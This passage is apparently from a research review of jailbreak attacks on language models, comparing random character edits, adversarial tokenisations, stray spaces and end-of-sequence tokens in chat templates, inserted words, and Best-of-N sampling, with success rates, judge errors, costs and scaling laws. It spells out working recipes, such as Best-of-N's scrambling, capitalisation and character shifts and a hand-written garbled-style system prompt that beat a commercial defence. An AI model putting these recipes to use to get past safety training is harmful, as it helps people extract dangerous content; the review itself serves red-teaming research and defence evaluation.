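| Unedited request | 23.6% | 44.9% |
| Random suffix | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| Random deletion | 40.0% | 48.9% |

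The 44.9% in the first row is not a matched baseline if the caption of the paper's table is right. The caption describes the "None" column, which covers unedited requests, as a one-attempt rate, but the description of the method implies that each unedited request got 25 samples.

The rates are easier to explain with 25 samples than with one. A single draw at temperature 1 should give an overall rate close to the greedy rate, as it did in Broadwater's tests. For Llama 3 to go from 23.6% to 44.9% on one draw, it would have to comply with a net 28% of the requests it refuses under greedy decoding, which is hard to believe. With 25 draws, if one success is enough, a compliance rate of 1.3% per reply on each of those requests would produce the same increase.

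The conclusion doesn't depend on this, though. If 44.9% were the rate for a single attempt, 25 attempts with the plain request would score at least as high and probably higher. The gain from deletion over a matched baseline would then be smaller than 4.0 points and might be negative, and suffixes would look even worse.

With 25 samples per request, resending the plain request at temperature 1 succeeded on 44.9% of requests, while random deletions under greedy decoding succeeded on 40.0%. An attacker who can set the temperature therefore gains more from doing so than from deleting characters. Combining the two adds only 18 successes out of 450 requests, which is significant only if fewer than 85 requests changed outcome in either direction.

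Random suffixes raise the success rate slightly under greedy decoding but lower it by 11.6 points at temperature 1. Two separate effects of random edits could explain this difference. Edits make the attempts differ from one another, and they may also raise or lower the average chance of compliance. Variety helps a lot under greedy decoding, because without edits all attempts would be the same. At temperature 1, sampling already provides variety, so edits mostly matter through their effect on the average. That effect seems to be negative for suffixes on Llama 3 and slightly positive for deletions. This is an inference from the success rates, but it would also explain why the corrected greedy results look bad for suffixes.

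Random edits can still be useful despite the results of the sampled runs. Some services don't let users set the temperature, or run at a low one, and the greedy comparison is more relevant to them. Results from 25 attempts also don't show what happens with the thousands that Hughes and colleagues allow.

### The comparison with PAIR

Vega and colleagues' main argument for the importance of random edits is that they take few resources. Other jailbreaks, they write, take substantial resources or some creativity, which assumes a capable attacker. They compare their edits with PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a 2023 method that uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on each refusal. PAIR also needs no access to the target's weights, so it is a natural comparison in that respect.

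Random edits take almost no computation to produce, so nearly all the computation goes into generating the target's 25 replies and checking them. PAIR also runs a second model to write its prompts, so counting only queries to the target understates the computation it uses. An attacker can send all 25 random edits at once, whereas PAIR must wait for each reply before writing the next prompt. However, PAIR can use information from a refusal, such as which word triggered it, while random edits make no use of earlier replies. The comparison with PAIR provides little evidence about optimised gibberish, because PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose.

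### Why damage to the words matters

Vega and colleagues suggest that character edits work better than random suffixes because of tokenisation. Deleting or altering a letter inside a word usually makes the tokeniser split the word differently, whereas a random suffix leaves the request's tokens unchanged. If refusal training has mostly taught the model to react to harmful requests in their usual tokens, the edited request may avoid a refusal while remaining clear enough to answer.

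Twenty-five attempts would be plenty to alter a word that reveals a request's harmful intent. If the request has 100 characters and only one eight-letter word reveals the intent, deleting five characters at random hits that word 35% of the time. The chance that all 25 attempts miss it is about 1 in 40,000. A random suffix leaves the word intact because it only adds text after the request.

Random edits alone can't confirm the explanation, since a misspelled word differs from the original in both spelling and tokens. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) separated the two in *Adversarial Tokenization* by changing the tokens but not the text. For instance, the Llama 3 tokeniser splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. The tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, and training uses only this canonical split.

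Their first experiment tested whether small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 understand the unusual splits. They used 15 multiple-choice questions and drew 128 random tokenisations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, so mild changes did little harm to comprehension.

They then took one request for malware and drew 16 random tokenisations at each distance, with 32 replies to each. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives high marks only to relevant answers that don't refuse. Scores tended to be lowest for the canonical tokenisation and rose with random changes. On Llama 3 they rose and later fell, probably because the model gradually lost the meaning of the request. This is good evidence that random changes to tokens can weaken refusal without any search, but it comes from a single request.

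Geh and colleagues tested a search over tokenisations on a larger scale. At each step, they tried the nearby tokenisations of the request and kept the one that made a chosen compliant reply most likely. On AdvBench, the average StrongREJECT score for Llama 3 rose from 0.02 with canonical tokens to 0.28, compared with 0.07 for GCG. The search also beat GCG on OLMo 2, by 0.21 to 0.04, but GCG was slightly ahead on Gemma 2, by 0.17 to 0.15. These results show that tokenisations that elicit harmful replies exist for many requests, but not how often a random one works. An attacker typing into a chat window can't choose the tokenisation directly, but can produce unusual tokens by misspelling a word.

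In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that extract one property from a model's internal activity. Tokenisations found by the search made it harder for a probe to detect the refusal signal. They impaired a probe for the request's topic no more than random tokenisations with the same number of extra tokens did. The model therefore still represented what the request was about, but its refusal signal had weakened. Adding that signal back into the model's activity restored the refusals.

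Another result from Wolf and colleagues bears more directly on misspellings. They trained models from three families to behave consistently when the same prompt was split into different tokens. The training made the models more robust to both adversarial tokenisations and character noise, but somewhat lowered their benchmark accuracy. Protection against adversarial suffixes was less reliable, and only one version of the training provided it on all three models. We would expect this pattern if misspellings and unusual tokens weaken refusal in much the same way, and suffixes do so partly in another. It isn't proof, because training for consistency might help with garbled words for more general reasons.

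Training on odd tokenisations of harmless prompts alone reduced the success rate of the tokenisation search on OLMo 2 7B only from 40% to 31.5%, even though the model's internal activity on retokenised harmful prompts had moved most of the way back to normal. A model can evidently learn to understand a retokenised request without learning to refuse it.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the effect of splitting a token depends on where the split is made. They split single tokens in 20 ordinary sentences at every possible point, 526 in all, and measured how well the base version of OLMo 2 7B then predicted a given continuation. The median split raised the loss by only 0.11, while the worst raised it by 4.02, which makes the continuation about 56 times less likely. Nearly 40% of the splits slightly improved the prediction. The sentences were harmless and the test didn't involve refusal,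 but if refusals are similarly sensitive to edits in a few places, many independent edits would have a clear advantage over one.

### Model size, quantisation and adversarial training

Vega and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to be safer under random edits. With GCG on Llama 2, by contrast, the 13-billion-parameter model was if anything easier to break than the 7-billion one. The difference may arise because larger models are better at recognising a harmful request despite spelling mistakes, which would help against random edits but not against a suffix optimised against the model itself. But no experiment has isolated this cause, and models of different sizes in one family can also differ in their training.

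By contrast, more aggressively quantised models tended to be less safe. Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, which slightly changes every calculation. People who run open models at home often use quantised copies, so a safety test on the original weights may overstate how well those copies refuse harmful requests.

The most instructive defence in the study is R2D2, a version of the open model Zephyr 7B introduced with the HarmBench benchmark. Its developers used adversarial training, running GCG against the model throughout training and teaching it to refuse requests with the resulting suffixes attached. R2D2 also held up against long random suffixes, so training against optimised strings appeared to generalise to random ones.

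Vega and colleagues then attached long random suffixes to benign prompts, and R2D2 refused those as well. It had apparently learned to refuse any prompt that ends in long gibberish, whatever the prompt asks for. Weaker edits got around the defence, which fits this explanation, since a suffix too short to trigger the refusal can still disturb the model.

Attack success rate can't detect a problem like this, since a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. Testing a benign prompt with the same suffix helps show whether the model refuses because the request is harmful or because the suffix is noise. Comparisons of random and optimised suffixes on hardened models need the same caution, since both may fail on R2D2 simply because they look like gibberish.

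### Tests on newer models

There appears to be no direct replication on open models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study in method, from IBM, is *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025). It tested seven models, again from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B. One of its attacks tried 100 random variations of each AdvBench request, such as shuffled or capitalised letters, and kept only the reply that a judge model rated most harmful. The result therefore mixes the effect of the variations with that of having 100 chances.

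Newer models have been tested against other attacks. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 published attacks on five open models, including Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-20B. The attacks include GCG and PAIR but not random edits to the text.

The closest test with a matched number of attempts is in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, which adds noise to the vectors inside the model instead of the text. Sending each of 100 harmful requests 20 times without noise at temperature 0.7 jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on 8% of them and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2025, on 16%. With fresh noise on each of the 20 attempts, all 100 requests succeeded on both models. That is a far larger gain over plain resending than Vega and colleagues found on Llama 3 for any of the edits described above. However, the noise affects every token at once, and the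 experimenters first tuned its strength for each model on a sample of harmful requests, so the figures don't apply to typing random characters.

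## Single characters, special tokens and inserted words

Vega and colleagues edited only the user's message, but a chat model also reads the chat template, fixed text that software puts around the message. The template usually contains general instructions, a label before the user's message and a final label that marks where the model's reply begins. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests with this template in place. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added one character after the final label, and many models stopped refusing.

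### One character at the end of the template

They discovered the effect by accident, when an error in another experiment put an extra space at the end of Vicuna's template. They then tested 14 open models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 AdvBench requests, with a keyword rule as the judge. A longer 2024 version of the paper by Lin and colleagues includes a test in which the added character was a punctuation mark drawn at random. For the five models in that test, the success rates in per cent were:

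| Model | Nothing added | Space | Random punctuation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 | 53 |
| Guanaco 7B | 36 | 100 | 56 |
| Falcon 7B | 73 | 84 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 | 39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Among the other models, the space raised the rate from 1% to 92% on the first Llama, from 22% to 79% on Mixtral and from 0% to 37% on Qwen2 72B, so large models were vulnerable too. The rate on Llama 3 8B rose only from 0% to 3%.

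The last column of the table compares one random perturbation with one plain attempt, so repeated tries can't explain the gains. The gains are 50 points on Vicuna and 18 to 24 points on Guanaco, Falcon and Mistral. The gain on Llama 2 is three requests out of 100, which could be chance. Characters that work are evidently common at this position, at least on models with weak safety training, but some work much better than others. On Vicuna, success rates for individual marks ranged from 7% for a colon to 91% for a less-than sign. The rate for a tab, which looks as blank as a space, was only 6%.

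These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the keyword rule counts gibberish as a success, and Lin and colleagues noticed that characters other than the space produced gibberish more often. They checked 80 replies by hand and agreed with the rule on 74.

The effect depends heavily on where the character is placed. When Lin and colleagues put the space at the start of Vicuna's template, just before the request, or just after it, the success rate stayed at 3%, the same as with no space. A chat user therefore gains nothing by typing a space after a request. The attacker has to control the template, as people who run open models themselves do. In the 2024 version, Lin and colleagues also mention tampering with a template in a shared software library, and note that an engineer could easily add a stray space by mistake. They present the space as a way to probe models, not as a practical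 attack.

Some commercial services let developers write the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling), which gives similar control. Lin and colleagues used this to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 11 single characters and one agreeable word. With a space, the attack success rate stayed at 0% on Claude and went from 19% to 15% on GPT-3.5. The best single character reached 33% on Claude (the letter u) and 58% on GPT-3.5 (the digit 1), though a 1 at the start of a reply has meaning because it begins a numbered list. On Claude, the agreeable word reached 68%, much higher than any character, so an attacker who can write the start of the reply has little reason to write something meaningless there.

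### Why a lone space has this effect

A token consisting of a single space is rare in English text because tokenisers usually merge a space with the word that follows it. Lin and colleagues ran six models' tokenisers on 10,000 samples of web text and looked at what came after each single-space token. It was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the tokenisers, and 53% of the time for Falcon's.

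This suggests that a space at the end of the template works by making a number the likely next token. A number begins a list, and helpful answers are often lists. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations with refusals removed, about 27% of the replies contained a numbered list. Once a reply starts as a list, the model tends to continue it, much as GCG relies on the model to continue an affirmative opening.

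The models' first tokens make the list explanation convincing for only three of them. None of the nine small models began its replies with a number without the space, but with it Guanaco did so 98% of the time, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%. The first Llama began with another space, which might in turn have led to a number. But ChatGLM mostly began with letters and Falcon with punctuation, and the space still raised the success rate from 8% to 62% on ChatGLM and from 73% to 84% on Falcon, so something else must be going on in at least some of the other models.

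Lin and colleagues also compared the most probable first tokens with and without the space. The two sets hardly overlapped for Vicuna and MPT, but were nearly the same for Llama 2 and Llama 3. They describe MPT as one of the models most affected by the space, but in their results its success rate rose only from 15% to 21%. A large change in the likely first tokens is therefore not enough to cause compliance.

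Llama 2 uses the same tokeniser as Vicuna and Guanaco, so its resistance must come from training. It normally starts every reply with a space token, which makes an added space familiar. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, adding a space token to the start of each example for one copy only. An added space then succeeded on 99% of requests to the ordinary copy and 23% of requests to the copy trained with the space. Other punctuation still worked on the second copy, so it had apparently learned to handle only the space, not odd characters in general. Llama 2 has similar gaps. A brute-force search for characters that work on Vicuna found mostly non-Latin ones, one of which also succeeded on 37% of requests to Llama 2.

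GCG did no better than guessing here. When run on Vicuna with a one-token suffix, it kept jumping between candidates, and the five it chose most often had success rates of 12% to 81%, all below the 100% for a space. Lin and colleagues partly blame GCG's affirmative target, which doesn't cover replies in other forms, such as lists. An attacker also has less need for a gradient when the suffix is a single token, because they can try every token in the vocabulary.

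The space did little damage to the model's other abilities. Mistral's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%. Refusal seems much more sensitive than arithmetic to the exact form of the template. Most models also gave more harmful replies when Lin and colleagues used another model's template. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues trace a common weakness in safety-trained models to their chat templates.

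### End-of-sequence tokens

A model's vocabulary also includes special tokens that mark structure. The end-of-sequence token marks the end of a text in the training data, and a chat model produces it to finish a reply. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (2024), Yu, Luo and colleagues appended copies of this token to harmful requests. They published the final version as *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2025).

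Unlike the space in the template, these tokens come directly after the user's words. A user can add them only if the software converts their written form into the special token, and services can prevent this. Yu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT's web interface filtered out such a token. People who run open-weight models can add the tokens without this restriction.

The experiments covered 12 open models from 2023 and 2024 and 128 AdvBench requests, at temperature zero. In the test of the tokens alone, Yu and colleagues tried every number of copies from 1 to 19 and counted a request as broken if any number worked. Success rates in per cent for eight of the models were:

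| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Any of 1 to 19 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0 | 71.1 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 0.8 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 5.5 |
| Vicuna 1.3 7B | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0.8 |

The tokens produced big gains on only three of the twelve models and added less than 11 points on the other nine. The gain differed enormously even between two successive versions of Vicuna.

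At temperature zero, a single attempt with the plain request is a fair baseline for testing whether the tokens matter. But like the greedy results for random edits, this comparison doesn't show whether adding the tokens helps an attacker more than resending the plain request at a higher temperature.

A bigger worry is that 19 attempts also give the judge 19 chances to make a mistake. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it passed a keyword rule and GPT-3.5 also judged it harmful. On 200 hand-labelled replies, this combination was 92% accurate, against 67% for the keyword rule alone, and wrongly flagged about 6% of safe replies. The published accuracies and error rates don't quite fit together, but the combination is clearly better. If each of 19 safe replies independently had a 6% chance of being flagged, about 70% of requests would appear broken even if none was, which is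 close to the top two results. The true error rate on plain refusals must be far lower, because Llama 2 13B also had 19 attempts per request and scored 0.8%. But Vicuna and Tulu may give more confusing replies than Llama 2 does, so some of their gain could be due to judging errors.

Whether the jailbreak works can depend on the number of copies of the token. In one example, a prompt worked with five copies and failed with six, which is why Yu and colleagues tried so many numbers. They didn't use a score from the model to choose the numbers, so this is an unoptimised attack with many attempts, like trying 25 random edits.

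### Adding the tokens to other attacks

When Yu and colleagues combined the tokens with GCG, they fixed the number of tokens at ten. They allowed GCG up to 500 steps both with and without the tokens, which avoids the problem of unequal attempts. The tokens raised GCG's success rate by more than 30 points on both sizes of Llama 2, and by about 2 points on Vicuna 1.3, where GCG already succeeded nearly every time. They also raised the success rate of GPTFuzzer, a search that rewrites hand-written jailbreak prompts, by more than 20 points on Llama 2 7B and about 30 on Gemma 7B.

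Combining the tokens with simpler attacks was less useful. One such attack adds an affirmative opening after the request. On Tulu 2 7B, this attack worked on 3.9% of requests alone and 45.3% with the tokens, but the tokens alone worked on 68.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may require more tokens to overcome.

Yu and colleagues tested whether any ten extra tokens would have helped by running GPTFuzzer on Gemma 2B with different tokens appended. The end-of-sequence token helped most, and the tokens for the start of a sequence and for unknown text helped somewhat. Commas, full stops, the words "the" and "that", two rarely trained tokens and the padding token either gave no improvement or made the attack worse. The effect was therefore specific to certain special tokens, but the test covers only one model and one attack, so it doesn't rule out a more general effect elsewhere.

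### The refusal boundary

Yu and colleagues explain these results with a boundary inside the model between requests it accepts and requests it refuses. They made 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording, such as "commit insider trading" and "prevent insider trading", and plotted the vectors that the models compute from each request. The vectors for harmful and harmless requests were mixed together before safety training and formed separate groups afterwards.

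Appending end-of-sequence tokens moved the representations of harmful and harmless requests towards each other. Yu and colleagues infer that the token's representation lies near the boundary between the two groups and pulls both towards it. A few tokens may move a harmful request across the boundary and one more may move it back, which would explain the prompt that worked with five tokens and failed with six.

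The second part of the account concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. In Llama 2 7B, end-of-sequence tokens received much less attention than GCG's tokens. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model can still attend to the request, whereas a GCG suffix may lead to an off-topic answer. In one of their examples, the model's reply contained the words of a GCG suffix.

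The account is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. The plots project vectors with thousands of dimensions onto two, which can distort distances. The comparison of how close different attacks come to the harmless group uses a single request, and the attention result comes from one attention head in one layer. The plots also don't establish that the shift causes the compliance. Wolf and colleagues had stronger evidence for retokenised requests, because adding the refusal signal back restored the refusals. If the boundary account is right, end-of-sequence tokens should also make models refuse some harmless requests, which would be easy to test.

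Neither the single-character result nor the end-of-sequence result appears to have been repeated on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Whole words

Real words are the only meaningless additions that anyone can type and that a gibberish filter might miss. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (Levi and Neumann, 2024) inserts a few words from a model's vocabulary into a prompt. It sounds like the most relevant study, but its words are optimised and its goal is to hijack an application, which means making a program built on a language model ignore its instructions and print a phrase the attacker chose. This usually doesn't require the model to give a harmful answer.

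Their method scores candidate words by how close the output comes to the desired phrase, as measured with either Llama 2 or the older and smaller T5. It keeps up to three promising words and tries them at every position in the prompt, for ten rounds. Levi and Neumann tested it on 35 application prompts with greedy decoding. They compared it with the unmodified hijacking prompt and with rows of separator characters, such as dashes, in 15 lengths, with and without line breaks. The table shows how many cases succeeded with the unmodified prompt and how many more each method added.

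| Target model and phrase | Unmodified prompt | Separators | Words chosen with T5 | Words chosen with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, offensive | 0 | +0 | +0 | +1 |
| Llama 2 7B, neutral | 10 | +8 | +7 | +10 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, offensive | 3 | +18 | +11 | +13 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, neutral | 4 | +15 | +10 | +7 |

The optimised words did about as well as the unoptimised separators on Llama 2 and clearly worse on Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model from 2022. They are harder to detect, however, because one ordinary word was often enough. Getting Llama 2 to produce the offensive phrase is the test closest to a jailbreak, because safety training discourages such output. The method succeeded in one of 35 cases on this test, and that case took several insertions.

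Levi and Neumann did not test randomly chosen words as a control, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed. Their method makes many attempts per case, and if a random word in a random place solved each case 2% of the time, 100 attempts would solve about 87% of them. They remark that some of the successful insertions, such as "have", could occur by accident.

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses among ways of rewriting a jailbreak prompt. One experiment adds five new rewriting actions at once, including "add random token", but the paper doesn't measure the effect of that action alone. When the attacker picks it, a helper model adds two to five items to the start or end of the prompt, and unrelated words are only one of four kinds of item. The attacker did worse with the larger set of actions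 than with the original set on the four small models tested, which included Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The paper suggests that more options made learning harder, so the result is weak evidence about any of the new actions, let alone about random words.

Nobody appears to have measured how often randomly drawn real words jailbreak a model, compared with a matched baseline. *Jailbreak-Tuning* uses a single fixed word string, so it doesn't measure this either.

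They would probably have little effect on models such as Llama 3. Like random character strings, added words leave the tokens of the request unchanged, and "the" and "that" didn't help on Gemma 2B. Models that refuse less firmly, such as Mistral 7B, might be more susceptible. A proper test would draw new words for every attempt and compare them with a matched baseline and with random character strings of the same number of tokens. The comparison with character strings would show whether it matters that the additions are words.

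## Thousands of random variations per request

Suppose random edits break a request once in every 1,000 attempts on average. If a test makes only 25 attempts, all of them will fail about 98% of the time and the request will look safe. With 10,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024 and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, works at this larger scale. It is the best-known evidence that random edits can jailbreak commercial models.

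### The attack and its scoring

The test used 159 HarmBench requests, and every attempt combined three kinds of random change. The attack scrambles the middle letters of words longer than three letters, with a probability of 60% per word. It capitalises characters at random with the same probability, and moves 6% of the characters one place along the ASCII table, so that an "n" might become an "o". "Write a short poem about rain" could turn into "WtIRe A ShoRT peOM AuBOt rAIo".

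This changes the text much more than editing 5% of the characters does, and it alters nearly every word. Hughes and colleagues chose the strengths so that a person could still read the result. A 60-letter request can be capitalised in about $10^{18}$ ways, so the attack almost never sends the same text twice.

If a model refuses all 10,000 attempts at a request, a judge that mistakes one refusal in 10,000 for a success has a 63% chance of wrongly marking the request as broken. GPT-4o judged the replies first, and automatic rules removed those that had 50 words or fewer, mostly restated the request, or treated the garbled text as a code to decipher. People then reviewed every remaining reply and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

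The review also made the results slightly too low, because the attack stops at the first reply that the automatic judge flags. If a person later overturned that judgement, the request counted as a failure even though attempts remained. Hughes and colleagues say this is why success levels off at high attempt counts on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

### Results on models from 2024

Among open models, 10,000 attempts at temperature 1 broke 94% of the requests on Llama 3 8B (the paper sometimes calls it Llama 3.1) and 52% on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. The success rates on commercial models, in per cent, were:

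| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 85 | 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 85 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 74 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 63 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 42 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 30 | 50 |

The Gemini models ran with their optional safety filter switched off, as an attacker would presumably run them. Running the attack on GPT-4o cost about $9 with 100 attempts and $866 with 10,000, including the judge. On the cheapest models, the judge, which identified successful attempts, accounted for 95% of the cost.

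In the NeurIPS version, Hughes and colleagues added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the list of broken models. In an online comment, Hughes reported a 69.2% success rate on the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts and said its curve was similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Reasoning before answering evidently did not stop the attack on these early models.

The plain requests, sent once, succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Comparing these figures with the last column of the table exaggerates the effect of the edits, because that column allows 10,000 attempts rather than one.

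### Resending the plain request 500 times

Hughes and colleagues also ran a matched baseline, sending each unchanged request 500 times at temperature 1. Random edits succeeded much more often than this on all six commercial models. The exact margins are less clear, because the text and cost table in the 2024 version of the paper give different figures. After 500 random variations, the success rates are 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text, but 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude in the table. The text seems to swap the two models. If it also swaps the accompanying multiples, random edits succeeded 3.5 times as often as plain resending on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 22 times as often on Claude. That would fit Claude's very low success rate on a single plain attempt.

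The figures for 500 variations are probably also too high because of how the paper estimates results for fewer than 10,000 attempts. It shuffles the recorded attempts for each request and checks whether the success lands among the first 500. Each run ended at its first success, so a request that first succeeded at attempt 5,000 has one success among 5,000 attempts, and the shuffle puts it in the first 500 one time in ten. That request adds a tenth of a success to the 500-attempt figure, even though its first 500 attempts all failed. Requests that succeeded before attempt 500 always count in full, so the shuffling can only raise the total.

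A general formula for this kind of estimate appears in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study that combines Best-of-N with other ways of disguising a request. If $M$ stored attempts at a request include $k$ successes, the chance that a random choice of $N$ of them includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If $M$ is fixed in advance, this is a fair estimate of the number of successes in $N$ attempts. But if the run stops at its first success, then $k=1$ and the formula reduces to $N/M$, which is the tenth of a success in the example above.

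The excess happens to equal the slope of the published curve, measured as the rise in success when the number of attempts grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). That makes a rough correction possible. The plain baseline needs none, because its runs ended at 500 attempts. In per cent, and assuming that the paper did swap the two models:

| Model | Plain request, 500 attempts | Random variations, as published | Random variations, corrected |
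|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 66 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 57 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 23 | 15 |

On these figures, the edits still help on every model, by a factor of roughly two on Gemini, three on GPT-4o and 18 on Claude. These gains are far larger than the gain from random deletions on Llama 3 8B at temperature 1 with 25 attempts. The paper does not list a temperature-1 baseline for Llama 3 8B, so much of that model's 94% could come from repetition alone.

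The runs at temperature zero separate the effect of the edits from that of sampling more cleanly. Resending an unchanged request 500 times at temperature zero barely raised the success rate, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With random edits and up to 10,000 attempts, the attack worked nearly as well at temperature zero as at temperature 1 on some models. The drop in success rate ranged from 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, apparently in percentage points. Most of the success on Opus must therefore come from changing the text, because the small variations that remain at temperature zero also affected the unchanged requests.

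### Do successful variations work again?

Hughes and colleagues took the variations that had produced a harmful reply and sent each one another 100 times. At temperature 1, the variations succeeded again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% on Claude 3 Opus, 24% on GPT-4o, 26% on GPT-4o mini and about 15% on the two Gemini models. These six figures average 29%, but elsewhere the 2024 version gives averages ranging from 20% to 32%. At temperature zero, the average was only slightly higher, at 33%, but individual variations tended to succeed either every time or never.

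The attack finds some variations that are much more effective than average, though few of them are dependable. The paper's conclusion that the attack exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliable jailbreaks is therefore only partly right. Extending the published curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to a single attempt suggests that one random variation breaks about 4% of the requests. If all variations of a request were equally effective, those that had succeeded would succeed again only about 5% of the time, averaged over the requests that broke. They succeeded again 46% of the time.

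Hughes and colleagues could not identify what made these variations better. They found no significant relationship between the edits that worked and the content of the request. They also showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful variations and asked for a description of each list, but the descriptions did not differ in any useful way.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers roughly halved Best-of-N's success rate on Llama 3 8B, from 94% to 52%. Against the same defence, GCG had succeeded only 2.5% of the time on HarmBench, even with full access to the weights. This doesn't make random edits the stronger method, because Best-of-N had up to 10,000 attempts per request. But a defence can stop nearly all attempts by a standard optimised attack and still fail on about half of requests when an attacker without access to the weights can try thousands of variations.

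The circuit breakers also changed which requests were hard. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed. The rankings agreed fairly well for most pairs of models, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, but the correlations between the circuit-breaker model and the others were only 0.3 to 0.5. A defence that made every request harder by the same factor would have left the ranking unchanged.

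Gray Swan sells access to Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defences. With 6,000 attempts per request, random edits succeeded on only 5% of requests. The rate rose to 67% when the experimenters added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) with examples that taught the model to answer in the same garbled style. They wrote this prompt by hand after seeing how robust Cygnet was, so the 67% is the success rate of random edits combined with a prompt tailored to Cygnet.

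The defence detected many of these attacks, but only after the model had given some harmful information. About 90% of the Cygnet replies that the judge marked as harmful contained a notice that the defence had cut the model off.

### A power law in the number of attempts

Success keeps rising with the number of attempts, and it does so in a regular way. Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with

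$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. The left side is zero when every request breaks and grows as the success rate falls. Taking logarithms again turns the formula into a straight line with slope $-b$, so a power law is easy to spot on a plot with logarithmic axes. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts would halve the left side.

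Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41.2%, 62.7% and 78.0% at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts correspond to 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25 on the left side. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the value by about 0.53. If this continued, the value at 100,000 attempts would be 0.13, a success rate of 88%.

The slopes were similar for many of the models, but the starting levels differed widely. The law fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text, and tended to underestimate it for the models that were jailbroken most often. Hughes later remarked that circuit breakers change the slope "a bit" compared with Llama 3, so this defence may do more than lower the whole curve.

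Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that, if the law held indefinitely, the model would eventually comply with every request. But the formula was fitted to the average over 159 requests, so it is weak evidence about the hardest ones.

### Why requests of unequal difficulty produce such a law

If each attempt at a single request has the same chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the slower power-law trend comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty.

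The following table gives the success rate, in per cent, for three imaginary sets of requests:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1.0 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 1.0 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% for a quarter each | 2.8 | 43.5 | 68.2 | 90.8 |

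The first two sets look identical after one attempt. After 1,000, every request in the first set has broken, but only half of those in the second have, and the rest never will. The last two sets look identical after 100 attempts and are 40 points apart after 10,000. The third set resembles the real data, in which the number of attempts each HarmBench request needed was spread roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude.

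Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, based a forecasting method on these differences in difficulty. They assume that the chance of success per attempt, $\theta$, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution:

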